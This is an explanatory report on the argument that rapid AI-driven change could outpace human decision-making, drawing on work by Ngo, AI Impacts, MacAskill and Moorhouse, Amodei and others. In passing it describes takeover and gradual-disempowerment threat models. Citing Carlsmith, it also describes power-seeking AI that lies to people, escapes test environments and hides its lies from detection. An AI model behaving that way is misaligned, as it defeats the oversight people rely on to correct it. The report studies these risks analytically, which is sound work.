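# Rapid AI-driven change as a source of risk, and why it would be hard to steer

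## The argument and where it comes from

Rapid AI-driven change is one of several reasons that researchers and writers give for thinking advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous. AI systems able to do most research and most skilled work could transform the economy, warfare and politics within a few decades or less, and people might have too little time to notice problems and fix them. These problems could arise even if every system did what its owners asked.

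In this report, steering means deliberate human influence on the direction or pace of a large social change, including noticing problems and correcting them in time. Flourishing means that people, and any other beings whose welfare matters, live well. Philosophers disagree about what living well involves, though extinction or permanent tyranny would count against it on nearly any account. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems, so their capabilities grow at an increasing rate. Response lag is the time between a problem's first appearance and an effective response to it.

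The most compact statement of the case, *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, an undated essay on a personal website, has two premises. AI will probably bring more change in a short time than people have seen since the species began. Change like that is hard to steer, particularly when the technology is new and the powerful parties involved have different interests. The result could therefore be badly at odds with human flourishing. With the steps that longer versions add, the argument runs:

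1. AI could replace human labour in research and production.
2. Replacement on that scale could transform society faster than farming or industry did.
3. People and institutions need time to notice a problem, understand it and correct course.
4. The parties involved (states, companies, individuals, perhaps AI systems themselves) want different things.
5. So the outcome may be one that few of them would have chosen.

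Premises 1 and 2 are forecasts about technology, while 3 and 4 are claims about people and institutions, and a critic can dispute either pair. The last line uses "may" because *A simple argument* deliberately leaves open how likely a bad outcome is. This makes the conclusion hard to reject but also rather weak, since almost any large technology could turn out badly. Anyone who wants to justify giving something up to avoid the danger needs a probability, which has to come from the details of premises 2 to 4.

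### Faster than anything since *Homo sapiens*

*A simple argument* literally states that a short period would bring more change than the roughly 300,000 years of human history before it, including the arrival of farming, cities, writing and engines. A milder reading of this comparison is that change per year would be faster than in any earlier period.

How fast a change happens is separate from how large it is. The move from foraging to farming was enormous, but it took thousands of years. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, mentions researchers who think AI could fit a century of progress into a decade. That would be ten times the usual rate, but the total change would still be one century's worth, much less than the change since the Stone Age.

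Even the strong test depends on how change is measured. When a quantity doubles, it gains as much as it had gained in all its earlier history, so the world economy passes the test in absolute output every time it doubles, with or without AI. If change is measured in doublings instead, the coming years would need to contain more doublings than the entire past, which is a far larger claim than a century of change in a decade. 80,000 Hours calls economic output an imperfect indicator and cares more about qualitative change in how people live, which has no agreed measure.

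Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, separate the size of a technological change from its speed. They classify changes by whether anyone could practically reverse them, how many areas of life they touch and how extreme they are, and they treat the timeframe as a further question. Nuclear weapons changed warfare irreversibly, but their effects stayed within a narrow domain. Electricity changed almost everything, but it did not by itself change the long-run trend in measures of human welfare as the industrial revolution did. They suggest that a change only as large as electricity could still cause unusual trouble if it came quickly, because entrepreneurs, who found new uses for workers displaced by earlier technologies, might not do so in time.

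The argument also doesn't require change to be faster than ever before. Premise 3 requires only that some problems become irreversible before an effective response arrives. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible when no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. They connect this with lock-in and give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which is still used even though the typewriters it was made for have been replaced. Lock-in is tolerable for a poor keyboard layout, but it may not be for a poor division of military or political power.

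80,000 Hours illustrates the response lag with global warming, where about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings and the Paris climate agreement. By the definition above, the lag was even longer, since signing an agreement is not yet an effective response. But the length of the lag is not fixed. A problem that unfolds slowly probably gets a slow response, and one case cannot show how the same governments would act under real time pressure.

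### Origins

The idea is older than AI safety as a field. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Von Neumann's own *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) contains an early form of premise 3. He observed that human reaction times and habits fix most time scales, so faster machines had mostly let people act over larger areas in the same time as before. He thought further acceleration could no longer be absorbed in this way, because the effects of technology now reached across the whole earth.

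The mechanism for rapid change comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Half a century later the arguments had multiplied enough to need sorting. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, came away from a conference struck by how much the attendees' reasons for concern differed, and listed six:

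- A superintelligent system that maximises a badly specified goal would seize control and leave little of what people value.
- Even with a perfect specification, nobody knows how to build a system that actually tries to meet it.
- AI systems built by familiar methods could come to dominate the economy, while competition punishes whoever slows down to align them.
- No person or committee can be trusted with absolute power over very long periods, so aligning AI with its owner's values is not enough.
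- People could misuse AI that works exactly as intended, or make catastrophic mistakes with it.
- AI will have a very large impact on the world, so finding out how to direct that impact could be very valuable.

Ngo calls the last of these the argument from large impacts and gives a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that advanced AI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution and will therefore affect the long-term future. The strong version is that people control the world through their intelligence, so entities much more intelligent than people will end up controlling the future unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it.

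Neither version is about speed. Elsewhere in the list Ngo treats speed as a danger, for instance because AI could invent very destructive weapons much faster than people can, but a remark on the weak version suggests that speed could also help. The researcher Ben Garfinkel had noted that a large impact is worth working on only if people can influence it, and they may not have been able to influence the industrial revolution. Ngo guessed that AI would be easier to influence because it would come faster and concentrate power in fewer hands during the transition. That is a real challenge to premise 3, but it doesn't settle who would hold the power, and a small group might effectively steer towards an outcome that everyone else would have refused.

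Ngo was also uneasy about the length of the list. When a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons, that is a warning sign of motivated reasoning. But people who worried about nuclear weapons before they existed could have given at least four reasons (deliberate use, accident, a runaway chain reaction, political instability), and their concern would still have been sound.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, later wrote out several of these arguments in steps. Its *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) concludes that AI is especially worth trying to influence, which doesn't show that AI will go badly ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss). Large effects alone are weak evidence of danger. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* points out that the continued production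 of electricity also has enormous effects, and nobody regards power companies as an existential risk for that reason.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, written by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024, made speed a separate argument. It has four steps. First, advancing AI may produce very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. Second, faster change reduces people's control, because making better-than-random choices takes time. Third, events could move so fast that people have almost no involvement in them. Fourth, if people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

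The page illustrates the second step with a car. Stopping distance includes the distance the car travels before the driver reacts, so perfect brakes do not help a driver who has no time to use them. Similarly, a government could have ample legal power over a technology and still use it too late. The fourth step makes the boldest claim, and AI Impacts lists the obvious objection that deliberate steering may never have played a large part in civilisation's survival. If past generations mostly survived without it, losing it would be less dangerous than the argument implies.

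AI Impacts distinguishes four things that could be fast:

- AI systems may act faster than the people they replace.
- New AI systems may appear faster than earlier technologies of similar importance did.
- AI may produce other inventions, such as weapons, at unusual speed.
- Technological change may pass into social change faster than before.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. A laboratory can release a new model every few months while hospitals and courts work much as before. AI Impacts also notes that AI will probably help people detect and respond to risks faster, and that the same reasoning would count against a wide range of technologies without distinguishing the dangerous ones.

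80,000 Hours gives the fullest version of the argument, in five steps: (1) AI could replace human labour in the most economically valuable fields; (2) this could trigger the next radical transformation of society; (3) the transformation could be extremely rapid, especially if AI systems take over AI research; (4) it would raise a range of major challenges, some of them existential; and (5) work on those challenges is tractable but neglected. The fifth step is advice about where to put effort, and a reader can accept the first four without it.

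How soon very capable AI arrives determines how long the world has to prepare, and how quickly society changes afterwards determines how long it has to correct mistakes. 80,000 Hours concedes that the feedback loop might never start or might fade, that tasks only people can do might hold up progress, and that its account of progress might leave out institutions and culture. In those cases it expects slower change and lower risk. It still recommends preparing for the fast case even if the chance of it is around 10%, because of how bad the worst outcomes would be.

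### How it differs from a machine takeover

The first argument Ngo lists is about AI systems taking power for themselves, and most of the others grew from it. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* gives a version with four premises. The first is that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. The second is that someone will build it, given the incentives and the difficulty of coordination. The third is that some of these systems will be misaligned, because alignment is hard and many developers may try to build them. The fourth is that disempowering humanity would be useful for a large range of misaligned goals.

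If alignment were solved, the third premise would be false and the conclusion would no longer follow, but the argument from rapid change would still stand. Even if every government and company had AI that followed instructions perfectly, each could order weapons, surveillance or market strategies that made sense given what its rivals were doing, and together they could produce an outcome that none of them wanted. AI Impacts lists this kind of competition as a separate danger, with the twentieth-century nuclear standoff as its precedent. Ngo makes a similar point about conflict between AI systems that are each fully aligned with someone.

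In practice the two arguments overlap. Part of Ngo's first argument is that AI would improve too quickly for anyone to notice and correct misalignment. AI Impacts cites only one favourable discussion of the speed argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in 2021, and it concerns the same danger. Carlsmith argues that if highly capable AI agents arrive soon after the first serious warning incidents, researchers and officials have less time to act on the warnings.

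80,000 Hours argues that rapid AI-driven change makes all the other risks from AI more likely and harder to handle. Misaligned systems have a better chance of gathering the resources to disempower people if businesses have already put them in crucial roles. New weapons do more harm if automated research produces them faster than it produces defences. A small group with a vast AI workforce needs less cooperation from everyone else, and could entrench itself before opponents organise. Even someone who thinks alignment is the central problem therefore has reason to care about the pace of change. These connections are also a reason not to add up the risks as if they were independent. AI Impacts cautions that several of the arguments are different descriptions of the same route to the same catastrophe.

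People who debate the prospect of rapid AI-driven change hold four main views. Some think technology would speed up while human thought, elections, courts and treaties would not, so change would outpace the decisions meant to guide it. Others think the main obstacle is rivalry, because companies and states with different goals would fail to agree on a direction or pace even if they had time to talk. A third group expects AI to spread through firms, governments and households about as gradually as earlier general-purpose technologies, which would leave time to adapt. A fourth group thinks fast change has dangers but that trying to slow it would do more harm than good.

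## The view that change would outrun human decisions

Speed alone cannot make change hard to steer. If every process in history ran ten times faster, including how people think, argue and vote, history would take the same course. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) raise this objection to their own argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and their reply is the core of the strongest case that change would outrun human decisions.

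MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that technology would speed up while much else kept its old pace. AI systems could do research around the clock, but people would still need years to learn a subject, and elections would still come at fixed intervals. They call this asymmetric acceleration, and compare it to slowing down everything that doesn't keep up. They also expect a century of progress in a decade. That forecast is disputed, but their reply applies to some degree whenever technology speeds up and people do not.

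### Two thought experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In this imagined decade, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts around seven months. The Cuban missile crisis, the 1962 standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. The Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

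Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the negotiations. He later wrote that if he and the others had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgement after the event and can't be tested, but the deadline he describes is close to the imagined 31 hours.

This first thought experiment doesn't fully answer the opening objection. If President Kennedy's mind also ran ten times faster, his 20 minutes would equal more than three hours of thinking at normal speed. So in the second thought experiment, technology changes as much between 1925 and 2025 as it actually did, but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. They have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act quickly, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more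 serious mistakes.

An obvious objection is that people who slept that much could never have invented the jet engine or the computer. In the past, technology could not get far ahead of human thought, because human thought produced it. AI that does research would remove this limit, and the argument depends heavily on this claim.

The gap would also vary between fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and other subjects where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation. They expect slower progress in drug development and particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. Drug regulators would therefore probably have more time to adapt than officials responsible for computer security.

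Some institutions add delays of their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the final trial results came out. They suggest one cause may have been a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The rule can't explain the whole delay, and lawmakers could shorten the notice period. So the lag comes partly from rules that people could change in advance, and not only from the limits of human thought.

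### Treebeard and Congress

Dario Amodei makes a similar argument about politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its time). He compares political institutions to Treebeard, a wise, treelike character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Two hobbits try to rouse him while an army cuts down his forest.

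Amodei says that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The US Congress can take several years to act on an issue. He thinks that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for systems that outperform people at most intellectual work.

Amodei accepts that governments should usually not use their grave powers hastily, so he doesn't think legislatures should simply move faster. But he worries that the policy steps under way in 2026 are at least a year behind the technology. He doesn't explain how he arrived at this estimate. Because he runs one of the companies that set the pace, he knows the technology well but has a commercial interest in which rules governments adopt.

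His essay ends more hopefully than the comparison suggests. He writes that Treebeard is waking up, because visible risks, early economic disruption and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually open to action. If he is right, fast change can shorten the response lag by making a problem hard to ignore. It is less clear that governments could stay this alert through a decade of such problems.

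### What people lose when time is short

The most obvious loss is time to deliberate. To decide well about an unfamiliar technology, officials have to learn how it works, hear from the people it affects and check the advice of those who want to sell it. If they are rushed, they can either skip some of this or decide late. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that leaders who don't learn the background before an intelligence explosion may not have time once it begins.

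Faster change would also give governments fewer chances to learn by trial and error. They often adopt a rule, see what goes wrong and amend it. If a law takes five years to show its effects, a legislature gets 20 attempts in a century. If the same amount of technological change happened in a decade, it would get only two.

Amodei's own policy advice shows how this can happen. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed safety laws would probably have missed the most important ones. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws, which would make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Stricter rules could follow once the evidence was clearer. By June 2026 Amodei thought it was clear enough, chiefly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier AI could threaten computer security.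 He proposed requiring testing by outside experts and giving the government power to block unsafe models. Waiting for evidence is sensible when a technology changes slowly, but here it probably contributed to the delay he now complains about.

Less time also makes warnings less useful. AI Impacts cites Joe Carlsmith for this point, which he makes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), about AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He expects weaker systems to do this clumsily, for instance by lying to people or breaking out of a test environment, and he calls such incidents warning shots.

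Carlsmith qualifies the point about time in both directions. Some responses are quick, such as recalling a product. On the other hand, slow progress would not guarantee a good response, for three reasons:

- Developers may fix the symptom and miss the cause. Penalising a system for lying could teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect.
- More capable systems may produce fewer warnings, because they can better predict which behaviour people will catch.
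- Some developers may understand the danger and carry on anyway, for profit or advantage over competitors.

He compares this with climate change, which remains unsolved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. The comparison partly weakens the argument about speed. If a century of notice was not enough, lack of time was not the main obstacle, and slowing AI down would remove only one of several obstacles.

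Many major decisions would also come close together. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's imagined compressed century, 30 former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year. Diplomats create the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months. The same fairly small group of ministers, lawyers and experts would have had to handle all of this at once.

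The decisions can also affect each other. Putting all advanced AI development into a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would put more power in fewer hands. A government that makes such decisions together has to guess how each will turn out, whereas if it made them one at a time, it could see the result of the first before making the second.

### Grand challenges

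MacAskill and Moorhouse give the name "grand challenges" to the developments that would demand the most important of these decisions. Their exact definition uses expected value, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the distance between two extremes. The worse extreme is immediate, painless human extinction. The better one is a civilisation where everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. In symbols, with V for the value of the future:

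|change in E(V)| ≥ 0.001 × (V_best − V_extinction)

Nobody can measure these quantities, so the formula is mainly useful for showing how broad the category is. A technology that let a tyrannical regime keep 1% of all resources forever could qualify even if it put nobody else in danger. The category also includes opportunities, because people can waste them. The full list has ten entries, including AI takeover and the ownership of resources in space. The three entries below show how a hurried decision could lead to lock-in that future generations cannot undo.

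**Concentration of power.** Dictators currently depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that obedient AI systems could end this dependence. Amodei also worries about automated weapons, because they are less likely than trained soldiers to object to an illegal order.

Suppose a government automates its army quickly because a rival is doing the same, and postpones deciding which orders the machines should refuse. A leader could use the army to seize power before that decision is made. Strikes and mutinies would then be much less effective. Opponents could not use a later, more capable AI system to restore the balance of power, because the same leader would control it.

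Faster growth could also entrench economic advantages. If two countries are on the same growth path but one is a year behind, the leader's economy is 5% larger when growth is 5% a year. When growth is 100% a year, the same one-year lead makes the leader's economy twice as large.

It is easier to agree on limits to power before anyone knows who would gain without them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think virtually everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once particular people see a way to gain that much power, they have a reason to resist new limits. Amodei suggests that courts or a legal review panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that governments should ban the domestic use of fully autonomous ones. Both measures would probably be easier to pass before a government has large numbers of these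 weapons.

With new weapons, the harm itself could be irreversible. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an engineered virus could spread faster than natural diseases and resist treatment, so that a single release could kill most people unless strong defences were already in place. Those defences might include stockpiles of protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. People have to manufacture and install these, while AI could speed up the design of a virus without anyone building much. A government that funds the dangerous research before the defences may therefore be unable to correct its mistake.

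MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. A state might be able to build such a force quickly and in secret. Drone swarms currently cost much less to build than to defend against, although that could change.

Even defensive technology can be dangerous if it arrives suddenly. A nuclear-armed state with effective missile defence could attack without fearing retaliation. A rival that saw this coming might feel pressure to strike before the defence was ready. If the technology developed more slowly, the two sides might have years to negotiate limits before either had such a defence.

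**The standing of digital minds.** Companies may create vast numbers of AI systems before anyone knows whether such systems can be conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two commercial pressures that would make the evidence harder to interpret. Customers want companions and assistants that seem human, so companies will probably build systems that act as if they have feelings, whether or not they do. Companies also have reason to train their systems to deny being conscious or to say that they enjoy serving people. A system's statements about itself would then be very weak evidence of whether it is conscious.

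If AI systems can suffer and laws don't account for this, the harm could be enormous. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory farming, in which people breed vast numbers of chickens for productivity. But giving AI systems generous rights could also go badly wrong. If each running copy had one vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would gain most of the political power.

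MacAskill and Moorhouse say that early decisions about AI systems' legal status could have lasting effects, but they don't explain how. One way is by changing who has the power to make later decisions. If the law treats AI systems purely as property, industries may come to depend on that rule and lobby to keep it. If the law gives AI systems votes, they could soon outnumber the people who want to repeal that right.

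MacAskill and Moorhouse give other examples of early arrangements that lasted without force. The internet still relies on early technical protocols, and the last major treaty on outer space has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. AI could make entrenchment stronger, since a regime could copy AI systems with fixed values much as earlier regimes copied their scriptures and constitutions. A decade of very fast change could therefore lead to a long period when little can change, which is why decisions made during that decade would matter so much.

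### Limits and objections

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress creates distinctive problems because human decisions would struggle to keep up. They explicitly do not argue that a century of progress in a decade would be worse than progress at the usual pace. They expect large gains in medicine and wealth, and they note that richer societies tend to spend more on safety.

They do think that rapid progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. But a higher yearly risk doesn't necessarily mean a higher total risk. Suppose a century's worth of new technology brings a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year for 100 years. The total risk is about 9.5%. If the same technology arrives in ten years, with a 1% risk each year, the total is about 9.6%. Speed makes the total clearly worse only if people handle each danger less well when rushed.

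AI Impacts' objection that the same reasoning would count against many other technologies also applies here. People once feared railways and vaccines, and 80,000 Hours agrees that such fears are often unjustified. The best answer is that most inventions speed up one activity, as railways did with travel, while AI that can do research might speed up most fields at once, including AI development.

This answer works if AI does have that effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that AI could be only as important as personal computers or the internet, and then the argument would apply no more strongly to AI than it did to those technologies. They point out that digital technology already develops faster than the laws and norms that govern it. A sceptic can reply that society has survived this gap so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a technology explosion (a large, sustained acceleration of technological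 progress, driven by AI doing research) would make the gap ten times worse. That figure is just the assumed speed-up, and nobody has measured how much harm the present gap does.

AI Impacts also notes that the destruction of humanity would be an extremely rare event, so anyone who predicts it should face a high burden of proof. This is a strong objection to confident predictions of extinction, but a weaker one to predictions of grand challenges in general, since coups and arms races are common in history and a development can pass the 0.1% threshold without threatening everyone.

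MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people should prepare without waiting for proof, because proof will come too late. They compare this to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. But insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and nobody has a comparable record for intelligence explosions.

Whether to prepare also depends on the cost. If an intelligence explosion has probability p, and a measure would prevent losses worth B if one happened, the measure is worth its cost c when p × B is greater than c. A measure that would prevent losses of 50 is worthwhile at a cost of 1 if p is above 2%, and at a cost of 20 if p is above 40%. Many of the measures that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, such as training civil servants to use AI, are cheap enough that a modest probability justifies them.

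Early rules can be more burdensome than they look, though. Amodei writes that when Anthropic set its own safety requirements in advance, those that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. A company can revise a voluntary policy fairly easily, but he thinks a law is much harder to correct. Detailed legislation against a danger that nobody has yet seen therefore needs better evidence than general preparation does.

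## The view that rival interests are the main obstacle

More time to decide helps only if the people deciding can agree, or if one of them can overrule the rest. Governments had decades of warning about climate change, and much of the delay in acting has come from disputes over who should pay. People who see rivalry as the main obstacle expect something similar with AI. Companies, states and citizens want different things from it, so even a slow transition could produce an outcome that few of them would have chosen.

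### Who wants what

At least seven groups have a stake in how fast AI develops and who controls it.

| Group | What its members mostly want | Where this collides with others |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Revenue, a lead over competitors, no disaster that would discredit them | Competitors, and anyone who wants them to slow down |
| Investors | A return on very large sums, fairly soon | Workers' wages, spending on safety |
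| Governments of rival states | Security, growth, no dependence on the other side | Each other |
| Workers | Income, decent work, bargaining power | Employers who can automate |
| Voters | Better services, safety, a say in what happens | Companies and officials who decide without them |
| People in countries without frontier developers | A share of the benefits, protection from risks created elsewhere | Governments and companies they cannot vote for or regulate |
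| Future people | A habitable world, and freedom to change what they inherit | Everyone alive now, if the gains come early and the costs late |

Suppose a government requires outside experts to test each new model for three months before release. The developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead, unless its competitors face the same rule. Its investors share the loss. Defence officials may worry more about a foreign rival gaining three months than about any flaw the tests might find. Voters get some protection, as do people abroad, who weren't consulted. Future people could gain the most if the tests catch a flaw that would have caused permanent harm, but they can't lobby for the rule.

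None of these groups wants a catastrophe, and many people belong to several of them. A nurse whose pension fund owns shares in an AI company gains as an investor from the same automation that may lower her wages. Much of the conflict is about how to divide the losses from caution and the gains from speed.

These conflicts also lengthen the response lag. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists several reasons why rules already trail technology. Companies know more about their products than regulators do, and they can pay more for skilled staff. Interest groups lobby to keep the subsidies and tax loopholes they profit from, which slows new policy. So some of the delay comes from people protecting what they have rather than from slow procedure, and giving a legislature more time would not remove it.

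### Disagreement about means and about ends

People can want the same thing and still fight over how to get it. Two governments may both care only about keeping their citizens safe, yet each builds weapons because the other might. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that parties who can't coordinate must spend some of their resources on military and economic competition, even if they would rather not, or their rivals will outcompete them. An enforceable agreement could let both sides spend less without either changing its values.

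People also disagree at a more fundamental level, about what flourishing is. AI Impacts treats this as a separate danger, which it calls "human non-alignment". People who broadly agree about good outcomes in the present world might choose very different ones if they had much more power, and others might regard some of those choices as catastrophic.

A utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, a deep ecologist values living nature for its own sake, and a Christian thinks people live well in relation to God. Today all three might vote for clean rivers and cures for childhood diseases. But if each controlled an economy a million times larger, the utilitarian might cover the planet with computers running blissful digital minds. The deep ecologist would see this as destroying nearly everything that matters, and the Christian might doubt that the machines have souls. Their values would be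 the same as before, when they could agree because none of them had the power to do what they most wanted.

AI Impacts counters that human values may turn out to be reasonably similar, possibly after long reflection, and that the same worry would apply to anything that gives people more power. The evidence on similarity is mixed. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites research across several countries which found that some things, such as social connection, matter widely, while the trade-offs between goods depend on context. But agreement about how to live well now is weak evidence of what people would do with vastly more power, for the same reason that the three voters' agreement was weak evidence.

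Laukkonen and colleagues prefer that people and communities decide for themselves what AI should help them pursue, because a system that pushed everyone towards one picture of the good life would be paternalistic. This works well for private choices, such as what kind of assistant to use, but it doesn't settle choices that people have to make together, including whether to create digital minds.

Speed might make such disagreements more dangerous. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, claim that societies have survived with inconsistent values and systems of government partly because slow institutions left a margin for error. They expect advanced AI to make events move faster and remove that margin. The claim is theoretical, and they don't measure the margin. It seems more plausible for military rivalry, where a mistake affects both sides at once, than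 for religious differences that need no joint decision.

A much richer future could also make some deals easier. The utilitarian might agree to leave the Earth wild in exchange for resources elsewhere in the solar system, which the deep ecologist may not care about. But each would have to trust the other to honour the deal decades later, when one may be far stronger.

### Losing control without a sudden jump

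Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the strongest case that slow change could escape human control too. They begin by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, and ask what keeps them doing so.

People influence society partly through deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because others depend on them. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through people who repeat them. People can refuse to cooperate in these roles, which gives them influence even if nobody meant them to have it. Kulveit and colleagues think this second source of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. AI that replaces human labour and thought would weaken it through many decisions that each look reasonable.

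A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does better and more cheaply will lose customers to one that doesn't. Firms can copy an AI worker almost at once, whereas a person needs years of training, and labour law and payroll taxes apply only to people. AI would take over routine jobs first, then decisions about what to produce and where to invest. As wages became a smaller share of income, workers would also have less influence as consumers. Total output could rise quickly while this happened.

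Governments funded mainly by taxes on their citizens' work have a reason to keep those citizens educated, healthy and reasonably content. Rentier states, which get most of their revenue from resources such as oil, depend less on popular consent. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. It could also automate its police and army. Officials could come to rely on AI to draft and interpret laws that no person fully understood.

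Culture could drift in a similar way. Ideas that ruin the people who believe them have usually been limited in how far they spread, because they need living believers to pass them on. If AI systems produced most writing, music and argument, and made up much of the audience, harmful ideas could spread without this limit.

Drift in one area would make drift in the others harder to correct. Wealthy AI-run companies could lobby for laws that suit them, and people used to AI authority would find those laws normal. People now use the state to restrain companies and public opinion to restrain the state, but neither method works well if companies, the state and public opinion are all drifting together. Kulveit and colleagues think people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to secure their own survival, without any AI system seizing power.

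Rivalry is the main reason rapid AI-driven change is hard to stop. A firm that refuses to automate loses its market, and a country that restrains its firms falls behind other countries. Even if every firm and country saw where the process was heading, each could still find it a mistake to hold back alone.

Critics reply that if AI systems do what their owners ask, the owners can ask them how to stay in control and can live on the income from their shares. They argue that the argument implicitly relies on one of two familiar dangers, either AI systems that don't follow instructions or a small group of people taking power.

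This is a good objection, but it gives most people little reassurance. Shares and welfare payments are only as secure as the government that protects them, and someone who can no longer earn a wage has little to fall back on if that protection fails. An AI system can also serve a company or a ministry faithfully without serving the public. The objection is stronger for presidents and chief executives, who would command the systems. They would lose control as well only if competition forced them to hand over decisions they would rather keep. The critics may therefore be right that gradual disempowerment would look more like oligarchy than like everyone losing power equally.

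A commenter on the forum post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, would solve this kind of problem. Corrigibility would let people reverse course, but someone would still have to choose to do so, and a firm that shut down its AI managers while its competitors kept theirs would probably go bankrupt.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds. He points out that such scenarios include plenty of feedback that worsens the slide towards catastrophe but none that slows it, so it meets no serious opposition. In the past, however, people have interpreted new technologies, organised for and against them, and changed their course. He borrows an image from Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through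 it.

Workers and voters would probably notice falling wages and unresponsive governments, but their ability to do anything about it would depend on when they acted. A strike does little harm to an employer if AI could do the strikers' jobs equally well, so people would have to resist while they still had leverage. Jedlička gives some reason to expect early resistance, since he thinks people may react to very advanced AI before it arrives. But he coins the term "social singularity" for the upheaval that anticipation alone could cause, and argues that the most serious disruptions may come from this as well as from advanced AI itself.

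The history of the British monarchy partly supports both sides. The king still appoints the prime minister and gives assent to every law, although he has almost no choice in either, so formal authority can outlast real power. But the way English kings lost that power was closer to the open conflict that Jedlička expects than to a decline nobody resists. Parliament's side won a civil war and executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688.

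*Gradual Disempowerment* is also hard to test. In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader wanted more concrete scenarios and clearer empirical claims. The argument has no timetable and doesn't establish how much influence people would lose for a given amount of automation. Kulveit and colleagues do suggest ways to measure the problem, such as tracking AI's share of the economy. They also discuss requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and strengthening democratic processes. Restrictions on AI would often make a country less competitive, so they would work much better if rivals adopted them too.

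If the argument is right, slowing AI down could help by giving people longer to organise before they lost their leverage, but it would not be enough to keep them in control.

### A race in which nobody runs out of time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how rivalry alone could produce a disaster. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

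Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more to the result than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own.

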